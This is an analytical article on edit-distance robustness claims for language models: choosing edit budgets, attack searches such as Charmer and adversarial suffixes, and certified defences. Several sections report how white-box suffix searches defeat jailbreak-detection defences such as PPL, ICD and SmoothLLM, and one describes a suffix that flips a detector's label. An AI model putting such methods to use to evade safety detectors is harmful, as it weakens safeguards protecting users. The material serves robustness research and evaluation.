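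Brute force reaches its limit sooner for token edits to a language model's prompt. At 1,000 prompts per second, testing all 4.1 million one-edit variants of a 20-token prompt takes a little over an hour, while testing the two-edit variants takes about 260 years. Brute force is therefore realistic for one edit on short prompts, and for somewhat larger budgets if strict rules limit the edits. Most other robustness claims need an attack or a certificate.

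### When the set contains everything

Once the edit budget k reaches the length of the original prompt, the set contains every prompt of up to k symbols, related to the original or not. We can turn any string into another by substituting symbols along the length of the shorter one, then inserting or deleting the rest. This takes at most as many edits as the longer string has symbols. For "sort", a budget of four covers every word of up to four letters, including "cat" and "jump".

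The shop's message has 22 characters. Without the rule about "not", a budget of 22 would cover every message of up to 22 characters in the shop's alphabet. An invariance claim would then require the model to give all of them the same label, which would make the model useless for classifying them. An absolute claim would still make sense, but the original message would no longer matter for prompts of up to 22 characters.

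At a budget of 19 token edits, the set around a 20-token prompt contains only about 0.02% of all 20-token prompts, because almost every other prompt differs from the original at all 20 positions. A twentieth edit adds the rest, so a set that contains a tiny share of these prompts can be one edit away from containing all of them. An invariance claim will usually have failed by then, because far fewer edits are enough to change the request.

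Some proof methods run into the same problem at a budget of one. They replace the set with a simpler region that contains it and prove the claim for the whole region. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe a version that turns each character into a list of numbers and records the lowest and highest value each number can take. Since a single substitution can put any character at any position, these ranges must cover every character at every position. The region therefore contains every sentence of the same length, and the actual one-edit set is only a tiny part of it.

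## Choosing the budget

A budget can be too small to cover the changes that occur in use. With k_max at one character, a claim covers "definately" but not "recieve", because swapping two letters counts as two edits. A budget can also be so large that the set contains prompts with a different right answer, in which case an invariance claim requires the model to answer those prompts wrongly.

One budget can have both faults, because edit distance measures changes in spelling regardless of meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) alter Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" takes four character edits and changes the line's meaning. Their misspelt version, "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?", is nine edits away, yet a reader can still make out the original, so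 any budget large enough to allow this harmless misspelling also allows the change to "winter's".

Research on image classifiers shows that an oversized budget can do harm. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2020 paper, searched the regions where classifiers were provably robust and found images whose correct label had changed. The classifiers got these images wrong because they provably kept the original label throughout those regions. The paper adds that robustness training can make a model too insensitive to real differences even within conservative bounds.

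### One token from a bomb to a cake

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give an example from screening harmful requests. Replacing one token turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", which changes the correct label from harmful to harmless. An invariance claim for this request fails at k_max = 1, because a detector that satisfied it and flagged the bomb request would also flag the cake request. Counting edits in characters doesn't help, because "how to make a comb" is one character away from the bomb request.

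They use this observation to set a maximum budget for every request. Let K(x) be the smallest number of substitutions that can change the right label of x. A set with a budget of K(x) contains a prompt that needs a different label, so an invariance claim makes sense only for budgets up to K(x) − 1. For the bomb request, K(x) is 1, so the maximum budget is 0.

On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, this ceiling averages 2.12 tokens, so making a request harmless takes 3.12 substitutions on average. For character substitutions, the average ceiling is 4.04. The paper labels these figures "Human", but they come from counting keywords.

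Neither average is a safe budget for the whole collection. At k_max = 2, the claim is still wrong for the bomb request and for any other request with a ceiling of 0 or 1. A developer can set k_max separately for each prompt, but a single budget for every request has to be at or below the lowest ceiling, which here could mean no edits. The ceilings also assume that only substitutions are allowed. Allowing insertions and deletions adds prompts to the set, which can only lower a ceiling or leave it unchanged.

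Counting keywords gives only an approximate ceiling. One of the paper's set-ups certified an average radius of 2.76 tokens, above the ceiling, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their count ignoring grammar. They treat removing "to" from "How to make an explosive bomb" as enough to change the request, because someone could fill the gap to read "How don't make an explosive bomb". A language model that has learned English grammar is unlikely to fill it that way. The count can also put the ceiling too high if it misses an edit such as "bomb" to "comb".

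### Errors that no model can avoid

Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, partly limits the budget. It is above zero whenever the same input can call for different answers. For example, "how to make a camb" is two character edits from both "how to make a bomb" and "how to make a cake". If a developer claims invariance within two edits of both requests, the detector has to label this prompt both harmful and harmless.

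If two prompts with different right labels are d edits apart, invariance claims for both can hold only if d is greater than 2k_max. Otherwise some prompt halfway between them lies in both perturbation sets. The same rule applies to error-correcting codes, for which Levenshtein introduced his distance, because a code can correct k errors only if its codewords are more than 2k edits apart. A developer who wants stable labels for harmless requests as well as harmful ones therefore needs a budget of about half of K(x).

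Chen and colleagues derive a second ceiling from Bayes error for randomized smoothing, which bases its decision on many randomly altered copies of a prompt. If the procedure hides each token with probability β, all K(x) keywords disappear from a copy with probability β^K(x), and nobody could tell from that copy whether the request was about a bomb or a cake. The detector's accuracy on the copies is therefore at most 1 − β^K(x). With β = 0.1, this limit is 90% for a request with one keyword and 99.9% for a request with three. The largest possible certified radius at this accuracy averages 2.10 tokens on AdvBench, almost the same as the keyword ceiling.

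### Invariance claims and absolute claims

These ceilings apply to invariance claims, which treat the original prompt's right answer as right for every prompt in the set. This avoids labelling each altered prompt, but it is valid only while the right answer stays the same. An absolute claim is that the model never produces a certain output, whatever the prompt asks. A larger set makes an absolute claim stronger, because a model that gives out bomb-making instructions is at fault even if the prompt is ten edits from the original and no longer resembles it.

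The wording of a claim about refusals affects how large k can reasonably be. "The model refuses every prompt within k edits of 'how to make a bomb'" is an invariance claim, and it is unreasonable even at k = 1, because a one-token edit can turn the prompt into a request for a cake recipe, which the model should answer. "The model gives no bomb-making instructions on any prompt within k edits" is an absolute claim. It stays reasonable as k grows, because it allows the model to give the recipe. A model that refuses everything satisfies both claims, so either one needs to be reported with a measure of ordinary helpfulness. Chen and colleagues address the equivalent problem for detectors by requiring no false alarms on several sets of normal requests.

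It is hard to make an absolute claim about a harmfulness detector's output, because whether "harmless" is correct depends on the prompt, including any suffix. Chen and colleagues argue that adding four tokens, "Do not answer this", to a request for bomb-making instructions makes it harmless. If they are right, a detector that still labelled the request harmful after every possible 20-token suffix, the length used in their own attack tests, would be wrong in some cases.

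Another developer might still want to flag that message. Both the right label and the ceiling on the edit budget depend on the labelling rule. Chen and colleagues instruct their detector to mark a request as safe if it is unclear or not explicitly harmful. Under this rule, an edit that only obscures the word "bomb" can change the right label. A stricter rule that flags anything suspicious would allow more edits but also cause more false alarms.

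For question answering, the budget for an invariance claim is often zero. Changing one character turns "What is the capital of Iran?" into a question about Iraq and changes the right answer from Tehran to Baghdad. In "What is 17 + 25?", replacing any digit changes the answer. An absolute claim is little help, because forbidding an output such as a customer's address would not show that the model answers questions correctly. It makes more sense to protect names and numbers from editing and then choose a budget for the rest of the question.

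A claim can also look absolute when it isn't. Chen and colleagues consider certifying that a model does not output "sure" as its first word, because many attacks try to force that opening. But "Sure" is also a reasonable way to begin a cake recipe, so this claim has the same ceiling as a claim about refusals. It also doesn't cover attacks that aim for a different opening. Chen and colleagues also describe using a judge to decide whether the output is safe. That claim is absolute, but they warn that their method may not give a practical guarantee for it, and they concentrate on the detector instead.

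### Typing errors

A sensible budget for accidental changes is based on the number of errors people actually make. A developer can collect real messages, have someone correct them, and compute the edit distance between the two versions of each message. The budget should then cover a chosen share of the messages, such as 99%.

The table illustrates this with an assumed 1% chance that each character is wrong, independently of the others.

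| Message length | Edits needed to cover 99% of messages | Share of the length |
|---|---|---|
| 22 characters | 2 | 9% |
| 100 characters | 4 | 4% |
| 1,000 characters | 18 | 1.8% |

Longer messages need a larger budget, but not in proportion to their length, because the error rate varies less by chance over many characters. Real errors may also cluster, because some people type carefully and others type in a hurry on a phone. If so, covering 99% of messages takes more edits than the table shows.

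The budget k_max should be large enough to cover the typing errors users make, but small enough that the edits don't change the prompt's correct answer. If no budget meets both conditions, the developer has to narrow the set in another way, for instance by protecting certain words from edits.

### What an attacker can write

A deliberate attacker can make as many edits as the purpose of the text allows. Morris and colleagues recommend a maximum edit distance for attackers who are willing to introduce misspellings. They contrast these attackers with someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker, who also needs correct grammar. People who download an illegally copied PDF may knowingly accept altered text, as long as the meaning survives. In each case, a human reader still has to accept the text, which limits the attacker.

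Someone attacking a chat model directly often has no human reader to satisfy. Maloyan notes that a prompt injection, an instruction planted in the input to override the developer's own, need not be close to any original prompt. If the input field accepts 500 characters, the attacker can write anything up to that length. The budget for this attacker must therefore cover every possible message, and only an absolute claim makes sense over such a set. A developer may still test or prove the claim within three edits of a prompt, but that limit is set by what the method can handle rather than by what the attacker can do.

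### Asking people what the altered text means

A developer can test whether a budget is too large by asking people if the altered texts keep their meaning. Morris and colleagues did this for TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with synonyms. Judges rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of at least 4 as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

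Both attacks had automatic constraints meant to preserve meaning, such as allowing only replacement words that a model rated as similar, but these constraints were too loose. In one film review, three substitutions turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's change from positive to negative counted as an error, though many readers would agree with the new label. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness had come from too broad a set of allowed texts.

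The wording of the question people are asked also matters. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if one says the opposite of the other. Asking about meaning avoids this problem, but meaning isn't always what decides the label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right label. It is therefore safer to ask people to do the same classification task as the model.

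A larger 2023 study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, supports the same conclusion. It asked 378 people to assess more than 3,000 texts from three data sets, some original and some altered by nine attacks. It concludes that the alterations change how people understand the texts, so the attacks fail at their purpose.

Other attacks do better. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a test in which workers hired online classified 100 altered texts from each data set. For IMDB film reviews, their accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered texts than on the originals. With 100 texts, that difference could be chance, and the test could also have missed a true drop of several points. The result is still plausible, since reviewers usually express their opinion more than once in a long review.

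As a control, workers in the same study also rated the similarity of two identical texts, which shows how far their ratings fall short of perfect when nothing has changed. The paper suggests that longer texts make it harder for workers to tell whether two versions are identical. Without such a control, a developer could mistake careless reading for a change in meaning.

These studies measured particular attacks, so they don't give a value of k_max for other tasks. They do show that neither a low edit count nor a model's similarity score can replace human judgment.

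### Budgets from earlier papers

Many developers will start from a number that someone else has used. Maloyan tabulates ranges for three distances:

| Distance | Range | Changes it is meant to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 1 to 5 tokens | token substitution |
| Levenshtein | 1 to 10 tokens | typos and short insertions |
| Semantic | 0.05 to 0.2 | paraphrases |

The upper ends of these ranges are large for short prompts. Ten token edits could replace half of a 20-token request, and one edit is enough to replace the bomb with a cake. The ranges are more useful for choosing which budgets to test than for deciding which prompts should keep the same answer.

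Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed their character attack, Charmer, 10 edits on most data sets and 20 on AG-News, because its texts are much longer. The attack usually needed far fewer. On SST-2, it changed a BERT classifier's answer on every sentence the classifier had got right, using 1.47 edits on average. Robust accuracy at 10 edits was therefore zero, but a classifier that withstood two or three edits on every sentence could also have scored zero. Reporting robust accuracy at one, two and three edits would have distinguished these classifiers.

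Using a published budget makes results comparable if the papers also share the unit, the permitted operations and the alphabet. Using the same symbol k doesn't guarantee this. In SmoothLLM, a defence for chat models, k counts changes to the attack instead of edits to the original prompt.

### A fixed number or a share of the length

Two character edits can destroy a five-letter message and go almost unnoticed in a page of text. This suggests making the budget a share of the prompt's length, and some evidence supports the idea. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the lengths of texts for which their small classifiers were and were not robust at one edit, using an exhaustive check:

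| Data set | Average length if robust | Average length if not robust |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 248.4 characters | 221.4 characters |
| SST-2 | 109.5 characters | 93.2 characters |

Longer texts were more often robust even though their perturbation sets contain more prompts. The authors suggest that changing one character is likely to affect the meaning of a long text less. The classifier's design may also contribute, because it adds up results from windows of 5 or 10 characters over the whole text. A longer text can therefore have a larger margin, while a single edit still affects only the few windows around it. The averages can't separate these explanations.

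Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by repeating each AdvBench request several times within one prompt. The table gives the average ceiling in tokens, first from counting keywords and then from Bayes error.

| Copies of the request | Keyword ceiling | Bayes-error ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 7.96 |

Each extra copy raises the keyword ceiling by 3.12, because the prompt stays harmful until someone has changed the keywords in every copy. The Bayes-error ceiling grows more slowly, so as copies are added, smoothing can certify a smaller fraction of the range over which the true label stays the same.

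In this experiment the ceiling rises because the prompt repeats itself. A long prompt that mentions the bomb only once still has a ceiling of 0. The same is true of a contract whose outcome depends on one clause. A budget of 1% allows ten edits in a 1,000-character contract, and inserting "not " takes four. In a 22-character message, the same budget allows no edits.

Setting the edit budget as a share of the text's length is reasonable for texts that make the same point many times, such as film reviews, but risky for instructions, contracts and questions. For the risky types, a developer can group prompts by length and choose a fixed number of edits for each group.

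### A procedure and a worked choice

The shop that sorts customer messages into CANCEL and KEEP can choose its budget by relabelling a sample. It keeps the rules it has already set for the alphabet, the positions and the word "not", and proceeds as follows:

1. Decide how often the right label may change. The shop accepts 2%.
2. Draw 500 short messages from real customers and record the right label for each.
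3. For each k from 1 upwards, make one random altered copy of every message, exactly k edits away and within the rules.
4. Mix in unaltered messages as a control. Ask three people to label each message CANCEL, KEEP or "can't tell", without showing them the original.
5. Count a change if at least two of the three choose the other label or can't tell.
6. Set k_max to the last k before the rate of changes passes the limit, allowing for sampling error.

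Unreadable messages count as changes because an invariance claim would require the model to guess the original label. Suppose that the shop gets these results, which are invented for the example:

| k | Changed labels out of 500 | Rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 13 | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 27 | 5.4% | 7.4% |

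The upper limit on the rate of changed labels allows for the chance that the sample contained unusually few changes. This limit is below 2% at two edits and above 2% at three, so the shop sets k_max = 2. Two edits also meet the lower limit on the budget set by typing errors, since they cover 99% of 22-character messages at the assumed error rate. If customers made more errors and the shop needed three edits, it would have to accept a higher rate of changed labels or restrict the edits further, for example to neighbouring keys.

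### What the sample can miss

Even a rate of 0.8% means many exceptions in a large set. Under the shop's rules, roughly 450,000 messages lie within two edits of "do not cancel my order", including "do not uncancel my order". If 100 of these messages had a different correct label, a random sample of 500 would miss all 100 about 89% of the time. Even if a sample of 500 contained no changed labels, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 2,700 messages. If even one message has a different correct label, a model can satisfy the invariance claim only by giving a wrong answer.

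An attack is much more likely than a random sample to find edits that change a prompt's meaning, because it searches for prompts on which the model changes its answer, and a good model changes its answer when the meaning changes. As the model improves, a larger share of the attack's apparent successes may be correct responses to a different request. A low rate of changed labels among random edits is therefore weak evidence that the prompts an attack returns will keep their original labels.

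Random sampling rarely produces deletions, so the shop can look for exceptions by sampling each type of edit separately. It can also use a computer to list the altered messages that consist entirely of dictionary words, which are the most likely to mean something new, and have people label that much shorter list. The list would still miss "uncancel" if the dictionary didn't include it, so the shop should also have people label every message on which an attack changes the model's answer, and count the changed answer as a failure only if the original label still applies.

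## Testing a model by searching the set

The edit budget usually allows far more prompts than anyone can run, so an attack has to choose which ones to try. It can test every prompt, draw prompts at random, or use the model's scores to guide the search towards a failure. Any prompt that makes the model fail disproves the robustness claim, however the attack found it. If the attack finds no failure, how strongly that supports the claim depends on the search method.

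### Exhaustive search

Running the model on every prompt in the set can confirm a robustness claim, but it is rarely practical beyond one edit. At one edit, this exhaustive search also shows how much a faster attack misses. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared exhaustive search with their character attack, Charmer, on three variants of a small classifier for each of four data sets. The share of texts still classified correctly under Charmer was at most 0.17 percentage points above the exact robust accuracy, and the two were identical in five of the twelve comparisons. On the long Fake-News articles, Charmer took about 70 seconds per article, while exhaustive search took 16 to 20 minutes, but Charmer saved little time on the short sentences of SST-2.

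### Random sampling

If a tester draws N prompts at random from the set and the model behaves correctly on all of them, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. This is because if a share p of the set broke the model, the chance of drawing no failures would be (1 − p)^N, which is about e^−3, or 5%, when p = 3/N. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Chen and colleagues use the 99% version for false alarms. If a detector raises none on 100,000 randomly altered copies of a normal request, they can say with 99% confidence that its false-alarm rate on such copies is below 0.0046%.

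A very low failure rate still allows many failures in a large set. The table shows how many failing prompts could remain after N draws without a failure, both in the shop's two-edit set of roughly 450,000 messages and among the 8.2 × 10^12 prompts within two token edits of a 20-token prompt.

| Draws without a failure | Upper limit on the rate | Failures possible in the shop's set | Failures possible in the token set |
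|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,350 | 25 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 135 | 2.5 billion |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 13 | 250 million |

One failing prompt is enough to make the claim false. If the shop's set contained exactly one failing prompt, 1,000 random draws would have about a 0.2% chance of including it. For a 95% chance of finding it, the shop would have to test 95% of the messages, even without repeats, so sampling would save little work over testing them all.

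Sampling is better for measuring how often ordinary typing errors make a model fail. The sampled prompts should contain realistic errors, because the 3/N limit applies only to the kind of prompt sampled.

### Greedy search with Charmer

A classifier's scores show whether an edit has brought it closer to a mistake, even if the label hasn't changed yet. Charmer uses the margin, the right label's score minus the highest wrong one. It treats a text of n characters as 2n + 1 slots, one for each character and one for each gap, including both ends. Every insertion, deletion or substitution then changes exactly one slot. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it, each round has four steps:

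1. Put a space into each slot in turn, or remove the space if the slot already holds one, and record the margin.
2. Keep the 20 slots where this test left the smallest margin.
3. Try every character in the alphabet, and deletion, in each of those slots. Keep the text with the smallest margin.
4. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise start another round from the new text, until the number of edits reaches the budget.

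The shop's message has 22 characters, so it has 45 slots. One round takes 45 runs of the model for the first step and 20 × 28 = 560 for the third. Two rounds take about 1,200 runs, compared with 450,000 for an exhaustive search.

The Charmer paper tested a BERT classifier on SST-2 at one edit to choose how many slots to try. The sentences had 214 slots on average. Attack success rose with the number of slots tried, but only slowly beyond 20. Picking the same number of slots at random did much worse at every setting, and Charmer's selection added only about a quarter of a second.

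Charmer keeps only the best text from each round, so it can miss two edits that work only together. Suppose the margin is 5, edit A lowers it to 3, and edit B lowers it to 4. Charmer keeps A. If the best second edit after A leaves a margin of 1, Charmer finds no successful attack with two edits, even if B followed by another edit, C, would have brought the margin below zero.

This weakness cannot appear with only one edit, because there is no second round. The close agreement with exhaustive search therefore shows that Charmer picks good slots, but it does not test the greedy step.

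The choice of slots can also make a difference when the attack is allowed more edits. Charmer-Fast, a quicker version of Charmer, keeps one slot per round instead of 20. On RTE, a data set for testing whether one sentence follows from another, a BERT classifier still got 10.45% of its originally correct items right under Charmer-Fast, compared with 2.99% under the full version. Both versions attacked the same model with a limit of ten edits, so the difference comes entirely from the search.

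### Accuracy at one and two edits

The next table gives accuracy under Charmer for the small classifiers that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained in order to prove robustness. It covers one of their three variants, the one with the highest clean accuracy on AG-News and SST-2.

| Data set | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.81% | 30.70% |
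| IMDB | 60.60% | 46.87% | 35.10% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 88.67% | 78.00% |

The second edit lowered accuracy more than the first on AG-News (15.7 points against 12.6) but less on SST-2 (18.1 against 21.1). A result at one edit therefore doesn't reliably predict the result at two. True accuracy at two edits may also be lower than reported, because the two-edit sets weren't checked exhaustively.

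The budget can also change which of two models is more accurate. A standard BERT classifier labelled 92.43% of SST-2 sentences correctly, far more than the small classifier. In an experiment that appears to use a budget of one edit, Charmer changed 64.02% of those correct labels, which leaves an accuracy of about 33%, compared with 48.81% for the small classifier. That 15-point gap is large, although the comparison is rough, partly because the small classifier ignores capital letters, so changing a letter's case cannot affect it.

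In the same experiment, Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained BERT on texts that an attack had altered:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Labels changed by Charmer | Labels changed by TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Against Charmer, one edit | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| Against TextGrad, a word attack | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training against character edits greatly reduced failures under character edits but did nothing against TextFooler's word replacements. Training against word replacements helped against TextFooler but made the model slightly worse under character edits. So a test that uses one unit of edit, such as characters, is poor evidence of robustness to edits in another, such as words. The 20.34% may also make the model look more robust than it is, because the model was trained and tested with the same search, Charmer. A different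 character attack could find failures that Charmer misses.

### Larger language models

The Charmer paper also attacks Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 chat model, which it uses as a classifier by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible labels. Each run of a model this large takes a lot of computation, so the paper uses Charmer-Fast and first narrows the search to the most important tokens. The table gives the share of correct labels that the attack changed, with the average number of edits in brackets. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

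| Data set | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% (1.74) | 99.39% (2.29) | 95.47% (2.55) |
| QNLI | 94.69% (2.21) | 96.95% (2.73) | 93.51% (2.40) |
| RTE | 89.55% (1.36) | 91.71% (1.78) | 97.10% (1.68) |

Llama 2 is dozens of times larger than BERT but was not clearly more robust. It did slightly better on SST-2 and worse on RTE. The extra narrowing may also have hidden some of its failures.

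The average number of edits also puts a lower bound on how many attacks would succeed with a smaller budget. Every successful attack uses at least one edit, so an average of 1.68 means that at least 32% of the successful attacks on RTE used exactly one. If fewer had, the rest would have used at least two edits each and raised the average above 1.68. Llama 2 would therefore have failed on nearly a third of the RTE items it got right even at k_max = 1.

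### From PromptRobust to recent models

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for chat models, instead altered the instruction and left the items to be classified or answered unchanged. It adapted seven existing attacks to produce 4,788 altered prompts for 13 data sets. On average, the two character attacks lowered performance by 17% and 21%, and the two word attacks by 31% and 33%. The average drop was 69% for Vicuna-13B, 51% for Llama 2-13B, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4.

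These results are hard to convert into robust accuracy at k because Zhu and colleagues group them by type of attack instead of number of edits. They also searched for one altered instruction that lowered performance over a whole data set, whereas robust accuracy allows a different failing prompt for each item. The true worst-case accuracy could therefore be considerably lower than they report.

The figure for GPT-4 is especially weak evidence of robustness because the researchers reused prompts that had worked against ChatGPT. Searching against GPT-4 itself cost too much. On MNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 did slightly better with the altered instructions than with the originals.

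More recent work covers newer models but mostly measures the effect of typical errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on five tasks, using typos that people had checked for realism. Both small and large models performed noticeably worse. This method samples prompts from the set without searching for the worst one, so the accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

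*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) sets the number of typos as a share of the words in the prompt. At 20%, a 10-word question would have two altered words and a 500-word document would have 100. A single result at that setting therefore combines very different values of k. To measure accuracy by budget, a tester has to count the edits in each prompt and group the results by that count.

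Even with the edits counted, the same number can have very different effects. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) measured how many of a fine-tuned model's right answers disappeared after changes that a reader cannot see:

| Change to the text | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic look-alikes, 10% | 5.7% |
| Greek look-alikes, 30% | 11.8% |
| Invisible variation selectors after 30% of characters | 54% |
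| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Invisible space after every character | 72% |

The Greek letters and the variation selectors involve similar numbers of edits, but the selectors led to more than four times as many lost answers. The number of extra tokens explains the results better than the number of edits. Across 16 kinds of change and three models, the ranking by growth in token count almost matched the ranking by answers lost, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. For a given number of character edits, prioritising those that break up tokens is therefore likely to find more failures than choosing edits at random.

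Most of these changes also need large budgets. Putting an invisible space after every character of a 100-character prompt takes 100 insertions. The edits that caused the 5.7% loss need a budget closer to those used in robustness claims, but they follow a fixed method. A search that chose the letters for each prompt could only match or increase the loss.

For free-text answers, Maloyan uses a stability measure of how far the model's output distribution moves after a small change to the prompt. This can reveal sensitivity that hasn't yet caused a wrong answer, but calculating robust accuracy also requires a rule for deciding when an answer is wrong.

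### Searching over tokens

Trying every replacement token at just one position takes about 100,000 runs of a large model. If the tester has access to the model's weights, gradients can narrow the choice. The model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient estimates how the model's output would change if one of those vectors changed slightly. The search ranks replacement tokens by this estimate and runs the model only on the highest-ranked ones. The ranking can be wrong because the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token swaps one vector for another.

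A comparison with random tokens shows whether the gradient helps. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) makes this comparison on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, placing random tokens at the positions that HotFlip, a gradient-guided method, had edited. Because the positions match, any difference comes from the choice of tokens. Chen and colleagues left the gradient out of their token search, partly because some defences make it impossible to compute. They also cite earlier work suggesting that the gradient adds little.

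They used this search to test defences for three open chat models on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, each followed by a 20-token suffix. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the defence held, as a range over the three models. In the first results column, the search had access to the chat model but not the defence. The second column shows a white-box test, in which the search had full access to both.

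| Defence | Defence unknown | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| PPL (filters out improbable text) | 70–100% | 0% |
| ICD (adds examples to the prompt) | 94–100% | 0% |
| Self-Reminder (adds a safety instruction) | 86–100% | 0% |
| PAT (adds a trained piece of text) | 86–100% | 0–2% |
| Uniform (replaces random tokens) | 92–100% | 82–86% |
| Absorb (masks random tokens) | 86–100% | 80–88% |
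| SmoothLLM (replaces random characters) | not tested | 62–68% |

PPL, ICD, Self-Reminder and PAT are deterministic, meaning they treat the same prompt the same way every time. They scored high in the first column because the search was run without information about the defence. When the search included that information, they failed on almost every request. Chen and colleagues still consider them the most practical defences available, because real attackers often have limited information. But the white-box figures replace the earlier ones as evidence about every suffix of 20 tokens.

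Small details of a search can greatly affect measured robustness. When the tokens a search selects are converted to text and tokenised again, they may split differently, so the model receives a different sequence from the one that scored well. Chen and colleagues made sure the two sequences matched, and report that this reduced the measured robustness of most deterministic defences by more than 30%, even though the defences were unchanged.

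Testing a model against suffixes of one length doesn't show whether it resists shorter ones. Chen and colleagues describe a defence that deletes the last two tokens of every prompt. It removes any two-token suffix completely, but if the suffix has one token, it also deletes the last token of the request. A claim about every suffix of up to 20 tokens therefore needs a test at each length.

### "Do not answer this question"

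Chen and colleagues argue that the white-box scores of three randomized defences, Uniform, Absorb and SmoothLLM, are far too high for a safety detector, at 62% to 88%. A 20-token suffix has room for "do not answer this question". In their view, adding this makes a request for bomb-making instructions harmless, so the label should change to safe. If the same suffix works for other requests, the detector's label is stable on almost none of them, and the search missed a short, readable suffix that changes it.

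Randomness explains how this could happen. A randomized defence alters each prompt before the model processes it, so the same suffix gets a different score each time. This makes it hard to tell whether a new token helped or the random changes were favourable. Averaging several scores reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many runs. Chen and colleagues report that their search did not reach a stable answer within 1,000 steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible suffixes of this length, so the search had covered almost none of them.

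Their evidence for the suffix is a single example. They report that the Absorb detector labels "how to make a bomb" as safe when the phrase follows it, and conclude that the detector's robustness could be 0% instead of 82%. In their results, 82% is the figure for Uniform on two of the models, while Absorb's figures are 80%, 86% and 88%. The phrase doesn't depend on the subject of the request, so it may well work for the other requests too. Testing it on all 50 would settle this and take far less work than the original search.

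Even then, the result would refute only the invariance claim. "Safe" is the right label for the new prompt, so the example doesn't show that a harmful request can get past the detector. It also wouldn't refute an absolute claim that a chat model never gives bomb-making instructions, because a model that obeys the suffix gives none. The search could therefore be badly wrong about whether the label is stable and still be roughly right about whether harmful answers occur. A failed search can't settle either question.

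The scores also don't show which randomized defence is best. Absorb scored 16 to 24 points higher than SmoothLLM in the white-box test, but Chen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly, and perhaps entirely, to Absorb's greater randomness, which makes failures harder for the search to find.

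## Proving robustness over the whole set

A robustness claim is still unproven when an attack finds nothing. A certificate can prove it, but for most budgets it has to cover every prompt in the set without running the model on each one. Most of the methods below classify many randomly damaged copies of a prompt and take a vote. If the damage usually removes the attacker's edits, those edits can't change the vote much. LipsLev instead calculates the most a single edit can change a model's scores.

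### Deleting words and taking a vote

*RS-Del* introduced randomized deletion for detecting malicious software, a task with two labels. *CERT-ED* applies it to text and extends the proof to any number of labels. For a given text, the procedure is as follows:

1. Delete each word with probability p_del, independently of the others, and close the gaps.
2. Classify the shortened copy, using a classifier trained on texts shortened in the same way.
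3. Repeat with new random deletions. The CERT-ED experiments use 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to calculate the certificate.
4. Choose the label with the most votes. Calculate μ, a lower bound on its share of the votes over all possible copies, and μ′, an upper bound on the runner-up's share.
5. Calculate the certified radius, rounding down:

r = ⌊log_{p_del}((2 + μ′ − μ)/2)⌋

The formula comes from asking how often the deletions remove everything the attacker changed. Suppose the attacker replaces r words. With probability p_del^r, a copy of the altered text has lost all r of the new words. The original text could have produced the same copy, because nothing marks the places where words are missing. The two texts therefore get the same votes from these copies and can differ only on the remaining share, 1 − p_del^r. At worst the winning label loses that whole share and the runner-up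 gains it. The label is safe as long as

μ − (1 − p_del^r) > μ′ + (1 − p_del^r),

and solving this for r gives the formula.

If μ = 0.95 and μ′ = 0.05, the fraction in the formula is 0.55. At p_del = 0.9, five replaced words can shift at most 0.41 of the votes, which leaves the winner ahead by 0.54 to 0.46. A sixth could put it behind, at 0.48 to 0.52, so the radius is 5. At p_del = 0.8, two replaced words can shift at most 0.36 of the votes, but three can shift 0.49, which could put the winner behind at 0.46 to 0.54. The same vote shares therefore give a radius of only 2.

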